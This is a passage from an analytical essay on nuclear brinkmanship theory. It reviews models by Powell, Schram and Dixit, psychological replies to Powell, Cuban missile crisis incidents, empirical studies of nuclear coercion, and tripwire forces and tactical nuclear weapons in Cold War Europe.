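Nalebuff's result, known as the neutrality of escalation, is a reason not to expect too much from a more frightening device. But it assumes that both sides know how fast the risk is rising and can quit at any moment. A government that needs a week to withdraw its troops cannot quit sooner when the risk rises faster, so a faster rise means more total risk. The result also leaves out costs that build up over time, such as keeping an army mobilised. If those are large, a state may have to quit a slow crisis when it would have stayed in a fast one.

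### Military strength and the risk it brings

In the auction, it makes no difference which side has the stronger army. Yet in some crises, leaders have had to weigh the military advantage of using more force against the greater risk of nuclear war. Powell adds this trade-off to the theory in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). In the model, a challenger decides how much force to bring, and the defender then decides how much risk of nuclear escalation to attach to it.

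Powell's main finding is that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. He also finds that when each extra unit of force adds more nuclear risk, large-scale fighting becomes less likely but small-scale fighting becomes more likely, so a defender who makes large attacks very dangerous may face more small ones. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

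Schram accepts that Powell's model fits the restraint India and Pakistan showed in the Kargil War of 1999, but doubts its assumptions. In the appendix to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), Schram objects to Powell's assumption that a defender can set the nuclear risk publicly and credibly. A real defender would like its opponent to believe the risk is high while keeping it low, so the opponent has reason to doubt what the defender says about the risk, though troop deployments are harder to fake. Powell also lets the defender change the nuclear risk without changing its chance of winning the conventional war, which is not possible if the risk comes from where the defender puts its troops.

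Schram's own model brings back the two limits from the start of this section in a different form. The defender has to be willing to fight, and the challenger has to find fighting too costly. As before, *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war and *n* is the rate of nuclear escalation. Deterrence requires that

*p* ≥ 1 − α*v*_D/(*c*_D + *nN*_D) and *p* ≥ α*v*_C/(*c*_C + *nN*_C)

where *v* is the value each side places on what they are fighting over, *c* is the running cost of conventional war, *N* is the cost of a nuclear exchange and α sets how quickly wars end conventionally. A higher *n* makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier. The table takes the costs that Schram uses in one illustration (*c*_D = 6, *c*_C = 1.5, *N*_D = 40, *N*_C = 30 and α = 0.2) and assumes that the prize is worth 20 to the defender and 5 to the challenger.

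| Rate of nuclear escalation (*n*) | *p* at which the defender will fight | *p* that puts off the challenger | *p* needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 34% | 65% | 65% |
| 0.03 | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| 0.06 | 52% | 30% | 52% |

A moderate risk of nuclear war lets this defender manage with a much weaker army. When the risk is high, the defender needs a stronger army again, because it will then fight only if it has a good chance of winning. If its army is too weak, the challenger knows the defender will give way.

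Schram thinks nuclear risk helped the West protect West Germany, which both sides valued highly. In Vietnam, where the stakes were lower, using tactical nuclear weapons might have forced the United States to send even more conventional forces just to remain willing to fight. This fits the simple model, in which the threatener prefers to withdraw the threat if the risk exceeds the maximum it can bear.

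*Threading the Needle* (2025) starts from the same trade-off but argues that leverage can come from threatening a nuclear-armed opponent with a limited conventional success. One condition is that the state making the threat can win the operation without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid. Nuclear risk is then mainly something the threatener has to manage. If so, some apparent victories for brinkmanship may have been due to conventional strength. A strong army usually creates both the threat of conventional defeat and the risk of nuclear war, so a historical case will rarely show which one worked.

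### Estimating the risk in the Cuban missile crisis

In the model of the crisis by Dixit and colleagues, each side gains 1 by winning, loses 1 by giving way while the other holds out, and loses *C* if there is a war. *C* may differ between the two sides, and each side knows only its own. The other side's *C* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 10. A side whose *C* is below 1 would rather have a war than give way, so each side has a 10% chance of being this hard-line, a figure Dixit and colleagues call a guess.

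Each day, both sides decide whether to give way. If neither does, disaster strikes with a probability that Dixit and colleagues set in advance, since they think neither leader had much control over it. They solve the game backwards from October 28 and get a threshold for each day. A side gives way if its *C* is above that day's threshold, so the sides still holding out are tougher each day. The last two columns of the table follow from their thresholds and daily risks.

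| Day in October | Risk that day if neither gives way | Threshold for giving way | Chance that both sides are tough enough to hold out | Chance of disaster from that morning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.9 | 97% | 16% |
| 19 | 5% | 6.9 | 47% | 19% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.3 | 19% | 27% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.9 | 8% | 35% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.8 | 3% | 47% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.4 | 2% | 57% |
| 28 | 100% | 1.2 | 1% | 71% |

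The first figure in the last column, 16%, is the risk for the crisis as a whole. The 58% total that Dixit and colleagues report does not follow from their numbers. The chance of disaster on a particular day is the chance that both sides hold out, multiplied by the chance that no disaster has happened yet and by that day's risk. For October 22 this gives 0.187 × 0.765 × 0.10, or 1.4%, and the thirteen days together give 16%. Even if every crisis that lasted beyond October 22 had ended in disaster, the total would be only about 25%. Dixit and colleagues seem to have given too little weight to the chance that one side has already given way.

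A risk of 16% is still alarming, and once the crisis had lasted ten days, the risk still ahead was higher. Kennedy made his estimate of 20% at the start of the blockade, and others attribute to him a later one of "between one out of three and even". The model's figures for the second week are similar or somewhat higher. This only weakly confirms the model, because Dixit and colleagues chose the daily risks in the middle of the crisis to match Kennedy's estimates.

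The total depends little on those daily risks. Halving the risk on every day except the last and solving the equations again still gives a total between 16% and 17%, because both sides hold out longer, as Nalebuff's result would suggest. Starting the game on October 22, when Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles, gives 14%. That date is arguably more realistic, since Soviet leaders could hardly respond to American pressure before they knew about it.

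The maximum loss from war matters much more. Dixit and colleagues tried values from 5 to 20 and found that the results "do not change substantially", but the total calculated as above falls from 30% when the maximum is 5 to 16% when it is 10 and 9% when it is 20.

Setting the maximum *C* at 10 also makes both governments very willing to risk war. By Powell's formula, a side with *C* = 10 has a resolve of 2/11, so even the most fearful leader in the model would accept an 18% risk of nuclear war to win rather than lose. In Powell's own example, half of all states would refuse a risk above 10%. If Kennedy and Khrushchev thought nuclear war was a hundred times worse than losing in Cuba, the model's estimate of the risk they would accept is far too high.

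The length of the crisis is evidence on the other side. With the model's original inputs, fewer than one crisis in a thousand reaches October 28 without a concession or a disaster, yet the real one did. Dixit and colleagues infer that both sides were very hard-line, or that they underestimated the danger until the last two days. Halving the daily risks makes a crisis that long about seventeen times as likely, which favours the second explanation. It could also mean that the daily risks were lower than Dixit and colleagues assumed.

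## Where the chance comes from when leaders still choose

In both Powell's auction and the model of the Cuban crisis, nuclear war happens with some probability if neither side gives way. In a real crisis, an aircraft may stray over a border or one ship may fire on another, but unless a machine has taken over the final choice, a leader still has to decide whether to respond with all-out war. A rational leader whose enemy can retaliate would always decide against it. The chance of all-out war should then be zero, and a threat that relies on that chance should frighten nobody.

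Powell made this objection in *The Theoretical Foundations of Strategic Nuclear Deterrence* (1985), before he built his own models of brinkmanship. He contrasted Schelling's risk model with a punishment model. In the risk model, escalation is outside the leaders' control, and a state gives way because it fears events will go further than anyone wants. In the punishment model, leaders stay in control. A state does limited damage and threatens to do more, and its opponent gives way to avoid further pain.

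Powell argued that once both sides had forces that could survive a first strike, only the punishment model was left. Neither side could gain by striking first, so a limited attack would lead to all-out war only if a leader acted irrationally. If such an act is implausible, Powell wrote, "there is nothing to be left to chance". In Schelling's example of daily missiles over the Soviet Union, the explosions would still hurt, but they would carry no danger of a wider war.

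A simple multiplication shows the force of the objection. Let *a* be the chance of a serious incident during a crisis and *h* the chance that a leader responds to it with all-out war. The risk of all-out war is then

*q* = *a* × *h*

Putting forces on alert raises *a*, the chance of a serious incident, but this achieves nothing if *h* is zero, and *h* may have to be fairly large. If *a* is 20%, *h* has to be about 24% to reach the simple model's 4.8% minimum.

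The objection is weaker if one side's forces are vulnerable, because a leader who expects to lose them may have a rational reason to launch first. It is strongest under mutual assured destruction, where Schelling most needed his threat to work.

### Accidents, self-control and control of others

The political scientists Pauly and McDermott replied to Powell in a 2023 article in the journal *International Security*. They accept that starting an all-out nuclear war would be irrational, but think a real leader might start one anyway out of anger, fear or error. An opponent who knows this has reason to worry even if the leader keeps full control of the weapons. Pauly and McDermott sort the sources of chance Schelling mentioned into three groups and ask who still has a choice in each.

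| Source of chance | Schelling's examples | Who still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Accidents, mechanical failure | The leader, once the accident has happened |
| Limited self-control | Panic, madness, false alarms, misread intentions | The leader, under strong emotion or on false information |
| Limited control of others | Authority given to commanders in advance, mischief, limited war | A subordinate, an outsider or the enemy |

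In their view, an accident alone never starts a nuclear war. Even if a nuclear weapon goes off by mistake, war follows only if someone responds with another. They therefore replace Schelling's slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and can choose whether to climb back up or jump further down.

Governments can plan to stop partway through an escalation. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on the article, includes an example from the political scientist Janice Gross Stein. During the war in Ukraine, US officials indicated informally that if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon, the United States would respond severely but with conventional forces.

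Accidents are therefore dangerous mainly because of what people feel and believe afterwards. Pauly and McDermott cite research showing that anger makes people take more risks and feel surer of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. A crisis also leaves little time, so leaders rely more on fast, emotional thinking and may have to decide before their anger fades. The desire for revenge matters most, because it gives a leader a reason to retaliate even when retaliation can no longer save anyone.

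Diplomats sometimes use emotion to pressure an opponent. During the Yom Kippur War of 1973, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned the Soviet Union not to send troops to the Middle East. Soviet Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin replied that in Moscow "they have become so angry, they want troops".

This research makes it plausible that *h* is above zero, but doesn't show how large it is, because people who take more risks when angry in an experiment face much lower stakes than leaders deciding whether to risk their own country's destruction. Fear may also be the stronger emotion in a nuclear crisis, and it would lower *h*. Stein suggests that researchers need to work out which conditions produce which emotion and what leaders then do.

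Leaders also depend on people who may not obey them. In September 1944, the head of the Royal Air Force, Charles Portal, told Arthur Harris to concentrate his bombers on German oil and transport. Harris kept bombing cities, and only 6% of the bombs his force dropped in October fell on oil targets. A commander able to fire nuclear weapons could disobey in the same way.

In a limited war, a leader may control every soldier on their own side and still not know what the enemy will do. In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy wrote to NATO's supreme commander that a few nuclear strikes meant to show resolve might prompt "unrestrained pre-emptive attack".

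Pauly and McDermott also describe a threat of this kind from 1757, when the French general Montcalm besieged Fort William Henry, a British fort in North America. He warned the defenders that once his cannon opened fire, he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week and then surrendered in return for safe passage. The allies, who had joined the campaign for plunder, did not accept these terms and attacked the British as they left, causing dozens of casualties. Montcalm's lack of control over his allies had made his threat truthful, but it also left him unable to keep his promise of safe passage.

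### The madman theory

President Nixon tried to gain leverage by seeming unpredictable. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, and called this "the Madman theory". To make this believable, he sent eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace in October 1969. But the North Vietnamese thought Nixon was putting on an act. One of their senior diplomats, Nguyen Co Thach, later explained that they could see American troops going home, so Nixon's "big stick" was getting smaller.

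Nixon pretended to have less self-control than he believed he had. In Pauly and McDermott's theory, leaders don't have to pretend, because both sides know that people under stress can lose their tempers. A real madman might attack anyway, so a target has no reason to give in to him, but an ordinary angry leader may calm down once the provocation stops.

That hope may not be enough. Pauly and McDermott conclude that the target has to trust the threatener to stop, and trust takes a long time to build. In the roundtable, they call the source of such assurance an open puzzle if the threatener's strategy is to lose control.

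### Three incidents on October 27, 1962

On one day of the Cuban missile crisis, three incidents nearly led to fighting that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted.

An American U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, was collecting air samples near the North Pole when the northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, got lost and flew into Soviet airspace. He got lost by chance, but American commanders had chosen to let routine flights continue during the crisis. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and American fighters took off to protect it. The American fighters carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles because, as Pauly and McDermott note, this was standard procedure during an alert. Officials had chosen that procedure earlier, without a lost U-2 in mind.

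The two groups of fighters did not meet, and Soviet leaders chose not to treat the flight as the start of an attack. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that his side could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. They had failed to reach their commander and did not have Moscow's permission. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had any control over the officers' choice. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed earlier that week to destroy an anti-aircraft missile site if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but Kennedy now decided to wait.

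The third incident involved B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. American ships, whose crews did not know about the torpedo, dropped practice depth charges to make the submarine surface. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

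Other Soviet submariners doubted Orlov's story. Arkhipov recalled that the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. Savitsky at first took this for an attack and wanted to dive. The evidence that the officers held a formal vote is weak, though popular retellings have Arkhipov casting the deciding vote against a nuclear launch. The accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing, but in both, the American commanders chose to press the submarine, its crew misunderstood what was happening, and its officers decided not to fire. It was partly luck that Arkhipov was on that submarine rather than one of the others.

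Each time, somebody who could have made matters worse held back, as Powell's argument would predict. But three incidents are too few to show that people will nearly always do so. Even if each had carried a one-in-three chance of leading to more violence, all three would have ended quietly about 30% of the time. The model by Dixit and colleagues gives October 27 a 75% risk of disaster, which is hard to reconcile with so much restraint unless people were very lucky.

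The incidents also differed in how much pressure they could put on the two leaders. Khrushchev knew about both U-2s when he agreed on October 28 to withdraw the missiles, and they may have hurried him. The nuclear torpedo on B-59 made the crisis more dangerous but gave the Soviet Union no leverage over Kennedy, because he did not know it was there.

### Losing control and giving it up

The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that wars begin because leaders lose control. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990/91), he argued that the idea of inadvertent war rests largely on one case, the July 1914 crisis that led to the First World War. He found little evidence for the familiar story that mobilisation plans overwhelmed the statesmen. He thought the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had given up looking for peace after weeks of strain and decided to let events take their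 course. Trachtenberg called this "only an abdication of control". Hymans and colleagues point out that other scholars dispute his reading of 1914.

If Trachtenberg is right, Schelling's threat loses its best-known historical precedent. An exhausted leader who stops resisting can still turn a crisis into a war, though, and an opponent might fear this as much as an accident. Jacques Hymans, who introduced the roundtable, sees Trachtenberg as an ally of Pauly and McDermott because both accounts make the outcome depend on particular leaders. But a nuclear crisis may give leaders a stronger reason to keep control than they had in 1914. Bethmann Hollweg could still hope that Germany would win, but a leader facing certain nuclear retaliation can't hope for victory.

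### Does psychology rescue Schelling's threat?

Pauly and McDermott's reply describes the kind of irrational act that Powell thought implausible. Powell had accepted that accidents or irrationality could leave something to chance, so the two sides disagree mainly about how likely irrational behaviour is.

The mechanism is still Schelling's when the danger comes from disobedient officers, unruly allies or the enemy's reaction, because the threatener does not control them. It changes when the danger comes from the leader's own emotions, as in Pauly and McDermott's version, where the enemy has to guess how the leader will feel. Schelling wanted to avoid that kind of guessing. He listed panic and madness among his sources of chance but did not explain how a threatener could rely on them.

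In the roundtable, the political scientist Marika Landau-Wells argues that the threat depends on whether the target can imagine a leader deciding to launch. Anyone who has felt anger or a wish for revenge can imagine it, so psychology makes more paths to nuclear war believable, but it does not always make crises more dangerous. Landau-Wells cites earlier work by McDermott and others in which the expectation of revenge keeps states from using nuclear weapons first.

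Joshua Rovner, another contributor, draws a less favourable conclusion from the same psychology. Leaders tend to overestimate how united and competent their enemies are, so they may mistake an accident for a deliberate act or assume that a disobedient officer was following orders. Kennedy and his advisers at first thought the loss of Anderson's plane was a deliberate Soviet escalation. Rovner also thinks a government that relies on chance shows it is unwilling to make a clear threat. Such threats may therefore neither win concessions nor cause wars, because leaders are too afraid of nuclear weapons to use them.

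Pauly and McDermott agreed in principle that psychology may limit the value of these threats, but said its net effect was still unclear. Their theory is deductive, and they use historical cases more to illustrate it than to test it. Determining whether brinkmanship works requires looking at who wins crises.

### Do nuclear threats win crises?

Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), studied crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. However, in their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), which builds on a 2013 article, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that compellent threats by nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than those by other states.

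| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1945–2001 | 1918–2001 |
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear powers, giving 52 observations | More than 200 compellent threats, most of them not between nuclear powers |
| States compared | Those with the larger and the smaller arsenal | Threateners with and without nuclear weapons |
| Success rates | 54% with the larger arsenal, 15% with the smaller | About 20% with nuclear weapons, about 32% without |

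Kroenig argues from brinkmanship that a state with a larger arsenal will run a greater risk, because it can destroy more of the enemy's weapons and expects to suffer less in a war. His result held when he allowed for conventional strength and for the possibility that states choose which crises to enter.

Kroenig's 52 observations are only 26 pairs of opponents, each counted once from each side. His percentages correspond to 14 wins for the stronger side and 4 for the weaker. If no pair had two winners and both sides were equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. But some pairs come from the same crisis, so the evidence is weaker than the 3% figure implies. The United States was also the stronger side in many of the crises, and it had other advantages besides its arsenal.

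A larger arsenal may not add much to resolve, either. In Powell's formula, if winning is worth 10 and disaster is worth −100, reducing the damage by a tenth raises a state's resolve only from 9.1% to 10%. Pauly and McDermott compare Kroenig's stronger state to a climber who tries to cut the rope before pushing the other off the cliff. If the knife is too blunt, or the other climber sees it and acts first, both may still fall.

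Even if nuclear superiority helps, pursuing it may be unwise. In *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, US Air Force major McGinnis-Welsh warns that Kroenig's theory could encourage an arms race that the United States could not sustain. McGinnis-Welsh would give credible deterrence priority over compellence.

Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are useful for deterrence but poor for compellence. In their view, the weapons are not much good for seizing disputed territory, and using them as punishment would do too much harm to the state making the threat. Nuclear powers may make different demands or choose more stubborn opponents, so the success rates in the table do not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Nuclear powers may also get some concessions without an explicit threat, and the data would not include these. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried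 to correct for selection and still found no advantage for nuclear powers.

Their data are also an imperfect test of Kroenig's claim. A nuclear power may fail to coerce a state without nuclear weapons because nobody believes it would use its own over a minor dispute. Such a failure is weak evidence of which of two nuclear powers would back down first.

Sechser and Fuhrmann have also written of a "brinkmanship myth", arguing that leaders rarely make threats that leave something to chance because they try to keep control in a crisis. Pauly and McDermott reply that researchers have looked for evidence in the wrong place, since chance enters a crisis even when leaders try to keep it out. This is a good argument that crises are dangerous, but it gives weaker support to the claim that danger wins concessions. If every crisis involves some chance, researchers would have to measure how much each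 one involves to tell whether chance made threats succeed.

Neither Kroenig's study nor Sechser and Fuhrmann's measured the risk that events would escape leaders' control. Kroenig compared arsenals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann recorded whether the threatener had nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis could support any of the three theories. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, as Kroenig would expect of the winner. It also had stronger conventional forces around Cuba and could have invaded, which fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's view that threats work when the threatener can take what it wants. Both leaders also had reason to fear that they were losing control of events, as Schelling's theory requires.

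## Troops and tactical nuclear weapons near the front

Governments tend to create a shared risk by putting soldiers or short-range nuclear weapons in an attacker's path, and rarely use anything like Schelling's roulette box. A tripwire force is a small force placed where an attacker must fight it, so that an attack is likely to widen the war. The force is too weak to stop the attack, so its deterrent value depends on what happens after the attacker defeats it.

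### The garrison in Berlin

During the Cold War, West Berlin was a Western enclave inside East Germany. In *Arms and Influence*, quoted in *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021), Schelling asks what 7,000 American or 12,000 Allied soldiers could do there. "Bluntly, they can die," he answers, and in a way that meant the fighting could not end with their deaths. He thought this garrison could apparently hold off the whole Red Army because the Americans had no graceful way to retreat. The city was also too small for them to overlook a minor encroachment, which made salami tactics difficult.

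A treaty alone is easier to escape than a commitment backed by troops near the front. The North Atlantic Treaty lets each member decide how much help to give, and the United States deliberately put such loopholes into its alliances. The political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1961 that the purpose of a tripwire is to involve the outside nuclear powers "by means of something stronger than a treaty contract". He saw no need for one to reveal an attack, which would be obvious anyway.

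Reiter and Poast find two motives mixed together in Schelling's account. A government that didn't respond when an enemy killed its soldiers would damage its reputation for protecting allies, and its public might also demand revenge. Both motives make a military response more likely, but neither explains how a fight over Berlin would lead to the destruction of American and Soviet cities.

### A series of tripwires

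Schelling had described that link in *The Strategy of Conflict* as a graduated series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism. The daily probability of all-out war rises as the enemy moves from one wire to the next. People usually imagined instead a single tripwire that would certainly set off all-out war if it worked and do nothing if it failed.

In Europe, the first tripwire might be a clash with a garrison. If the attacker overruns it, the defender sends reinforcements and the two armies fight a limited war. Either side may then enlarge the war by sending more troops, fighting over a wider area or using new kinds of weapon. Each step creates more opportunities for false alarms, misread intentions and disobedience. Schelling thought neither side could entirely remove this danger, even if both tried to keep the war limited.

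The threat of limited war therefore has two parts, the direct losses and the risk of all-out war. If the enemy attacks anyway, perhaps because it cannot restrain its own allies, the defender only has to run the risk it threatened. If the chance of all-out war is one in twenty, Schelling wrote, the odds of escaping it are nineteen to one. He concluded that a side in danger of losing a limited war might want to keep the risk of all-out war moderate but above zero. He suggested that such a risk may have restrained China and the Soviet Union over Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island just off the Chinese coast.

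The table below uses made-up daily risks for four successive wires. The attacker spends three days in the zone behind each wire and would lose 100 in an all-out war. The last column shows how much a zone must be worth to the attacker for it to cross the wire in front of that zone.

| Wire | Daily risk behind the wire | Risk over three days | Total risk so far | Value needed to justify crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
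| 1 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 6.2 |
| 3 | 5% | 14.3% | 20.5% | 16.6 |
| 4 | 10% | 27.1% | 42.1% | 37.2 |

An attacker that values each zone at 5 crosses the first wire and stops at the second. The rising risk gives it a new reason to stop, unlike the roulette box, whose weekly risk is constant. But the attacker still takes the first zone, so graduated wires are weakest at the edge of a large territory, though West Berlin had no first zone that could be taken at low risk.

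An attacker can also reduce the risk by moving quickly. If it crosses all four zones in 60 hours instead of twelve days, the total risk falls from 42% to 11%. An attacker that values the whole territory at 20 would accept a risk of up to 17%, so it would launch the fast attack but not the slow one. This assumes the danger ends with the conquest. If the defender still wants to fight, it can prolong the danger by sending reinforcements.

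### Would the deaths of soldiers widen the war?

A tripwire force raises the risk of nuclear war but does little to strengthen a weak army, so the defender may still prefer to give way. With the costs and stakes from the earlier table based on Schram's model, a defender with only a 10% chance of winning a conventional war needs a nuclear escalation rate of about 0.28 to deter the challenger. At that rate, the war has an 11% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. The defender would rather give way than fight such a war, so the threat fails.

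A garrison can make the threat credible again if the defender would lose enough by backing down after its soldiers are killed. Schram's formula does not include this loss, but it is easy to add. With these numbers, the garrison deters the challenger only if the loss exceeds about 5, or a quarter of what the territory is worth to the defender, because only then will the defender fight.

Reiter and Poast doubt that the deaths of troops compel a government to retaliate. By the end of October 1941, German submarines had attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men. There was no public outrage, President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment dropped by 15%. The United States also withdrew its troops from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing soldiers there in 1983 and 1993, without a public backlash.

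Beirut and Mogadishu are poor comparisons with Berlin, because the troops there were not guarding a close ally against a rival power. The destroyers are harder to dismiss, because much more was at stake in 1941. Although Congress loosened the Neutrality Act that November, the United States entered the war only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

Surveys give mixed results. Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more when the invader had killed 20 Americans. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain when four pilots had died. Both studies measured disapproval of a leader who backs down, not support for war.

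Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the tripwire more directly by presenting respondents with a range of conflicts involving troops stationed abroad, to see whether casualties raised support for intervention. According to Reiter and Poast, Musgrave and Ward found effects that were small, limited to certain contexts or absent.

Reiter and Poast also cite some evidence on the other side. In a survey about a deadly Iranian attack on American forces, the desire for revenge was a key reason people supported a nuclear attack on Iranian civilians. But they also cite Rachel Stein, who found that a vengeful public does not force a reluctant leader into war, though a leader who wants war can use the public's anger. If she is right, a leader can still choose whether to go to war after a garrison is killed, even though the tripwire was supposed to remove that choice.

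*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that small forces can deter an attack even without nuclear weapons, because they tie the defender's hands through nationalism. Musgrave and Ward's results count against this argument if nationalism works through public opinion. They count less against Schelling's series of wires, because a clash between two armies can get out of control before the public has formed a view.

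### Berlin, Korea and Belgium

Berlin is the best-known apparent success of a tripwire, but Reiter and Poast argue that there was no attack for the garrison to deter. The archives indicate that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev in the 1950s and early 1960s intended to invade West Berlin. Soviet and East German leaders discussed the East German economy, the flow of refugees and closing access to the city, but not an invasion, even as a contingency.

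This shows that the garrison did not stop a planned attack. It may still have had an effect, because leaders who think an invasion is far too dangerous have little reason to discuss one. The archives would look much the same whether the garrison deterred the Soviets from considering an invasion or they never wanted the city, so Berlin is weak evidence either way.

Korea is more informative because the attackers asked about the American troops. In March 1949, Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin's first question was how many Americans were there. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army that he put at 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained, and American leaders privately called the remaining force a "trip-wire". Stalin approved the invasion in April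 1950, after Kim promised victory within days. He told Kim that the Southerners and Americans "should not have time to come to their senses".

Stalin's questions suggest he cared about what the troops could do in the first days of a war. Reiter and Poast do not claim the withdrawal alone caused the invasion. Between Stalin's refusal and his approval, the Soviet Union had tested its first nuclear weapon and the Communists had won the civil war in China. Some historians have blamed a January 1950 speech in which US Secretary of State Dean Acheson seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter, but Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed it as a "smokescreen" in internal discussions.

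The United States intervened within days of the invasion, so the attackers were wrong to think they could win before American help mattered. Reiter and Poast call such a quick conquest a fait accompli. Even an attacker who expects the defender to respond may be tempted to try one, because the conquered territory can make a counterattack harder.

They make the same argument about Belgium in 1914, where Britain had stationed no troops. German generals already expected Britain to enter the war, but too late to save Belgium and France. A small British garrison would only have confirmed this expectation, whereas a larger one could have slowed Germany's advance and disrupted its plan. This is a counterfactual, and Belgium's neutrality would have made such a deployment politically difficult.

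A fait accompli works better against a tripwire that leads to a long conventional war than against one that may lead to a nuclear war. German generals in 1914 could hope to win the wider war, but seizing territory does not protect the attacker's cities from missiles. The cases from Korea and Belgium are therefore weak evidence of how an attacker who fears nuclear retaliation would act.

*Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) examines American forces since the Second World War. Adversaries were less likely to challenge a US ally when a larger share of US military capabilities was on its soil, and more likely to when a larger share was nearby but not on its soil. Nearby forces can intervene, but they leave others unsure whether the United States intends to. Schelling had warned against this kind of uncertainty because it invites an enemy to guess about motives. The study supports putting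 forces on an ally's soil, but it does not show that a small force is enough, because a larger share usually also means a stronger force.

### Nuclear weapons on the battlefield

During the Cold War, the United States also placed thousands of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe. These weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles, are meant for use on or near a battlefield. In his 1962 article "Nuclear Strategy in Europe", Schelling argued that their real value was in making nuclear escalation easier to believe, rather than in helping to win a land war. If the Soviet Union invaded, the fighting could turn nuclear in Europe and then spread to the American and Soviet homelands. Joshua Pollack, a former student of Schelling's, summarises this argument in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017).

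In a 1961 paper for the Kennedy administration, Schelling had applied this idea to the choice of targets. He thought that if NATO used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should pick targets more for the impression they would make on Soviet leaders than for their tactical importance.

An attack could lead to nuclear use without the president deciding to start a nuclear war. As enemy troops approach a nuclear unit, its commander has to consider using the weapons before losing them. Commanders may press for permission early or, if they can, fire without it. The fighting also destroys headquarters and radio links, so leaders know less about what is happening and have less control over it. If one unit fires, the enemy cannot tell whether it was an isolated act or the start of a larger attack. Both sides may want to stop, but neither knows where the other would agree to stop.

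In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken called NATO's nuclear system a "regional doomsday machine" and argued that NATO's strategy was credible because leaders would have had so little practical control over this system in wartime. In peacetime the nuclear weapons sat in storage sites that an enemy could easily hit, so in a crisis NATO would have had to disperse them among its armies. Political leaders would then have had to release them early or risk losing contact with the units that held them.

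Unlike Kahn's machine, Bracken's consisted of people, who could still refuse to fire. A crew about to lose its weapon can also withdraw or destroy it, and coded locks limit what a crew can do alone. Losing some artillery shells leaves a country's missile submarines intact, so its leaders have no reason to start an all-out war to save the shells. The pressure to use the weapons or lose them falls mainly on local commanders. That pressure therefore answers Powell's objection better for the first nuclear shot on a battlefield than for the step from there to all-out war.

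Dispersing the weapons also makes a crisis more dangerous before anyone attacks, because the opponent may take it as preparation for a nuclear strike. If the weapons stay in the field after the opponent backs down, part of the risk that was supposed to depend on its behavior remains anyway.

NATO adopted something like Schelling's reasoning within a few years, though Pollack regards this as a justification for weapons that were already there. The idea that nuclear dangers needed to be greater soon lost support. Schelling recalled in 2013 that some analysts had worried about "too much stability", which might let the Soviet Union attack Western Europe without fear of a nuclear response. He wrote that this issue "seemed to disappear" after the Cuban missile crisis.

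### Do nuclear weapons protect the countries that host them?

In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) compared two ways to make a promise to an ally believable. A government can tie its hands by making the promise public, so that breaking it would harm the government. It can also sink costs, for example by paying to station nuclear weapons in the ally's country. Using data from 1950 to 2000, they found that formal alliances with nuclear states appear to deter attacks, but that stationing nuclear weapons in an ally's country does not add to this effect.

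In their own summary, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser count 23 publicly known nuclear deployments since 1945. Many host countries were never attacked, but neither were many countries without such weapons, and the difference between the two groups was statistically negligible. They conclude that an American arsenal offshore would protect allies as well as bombs on their soil would.

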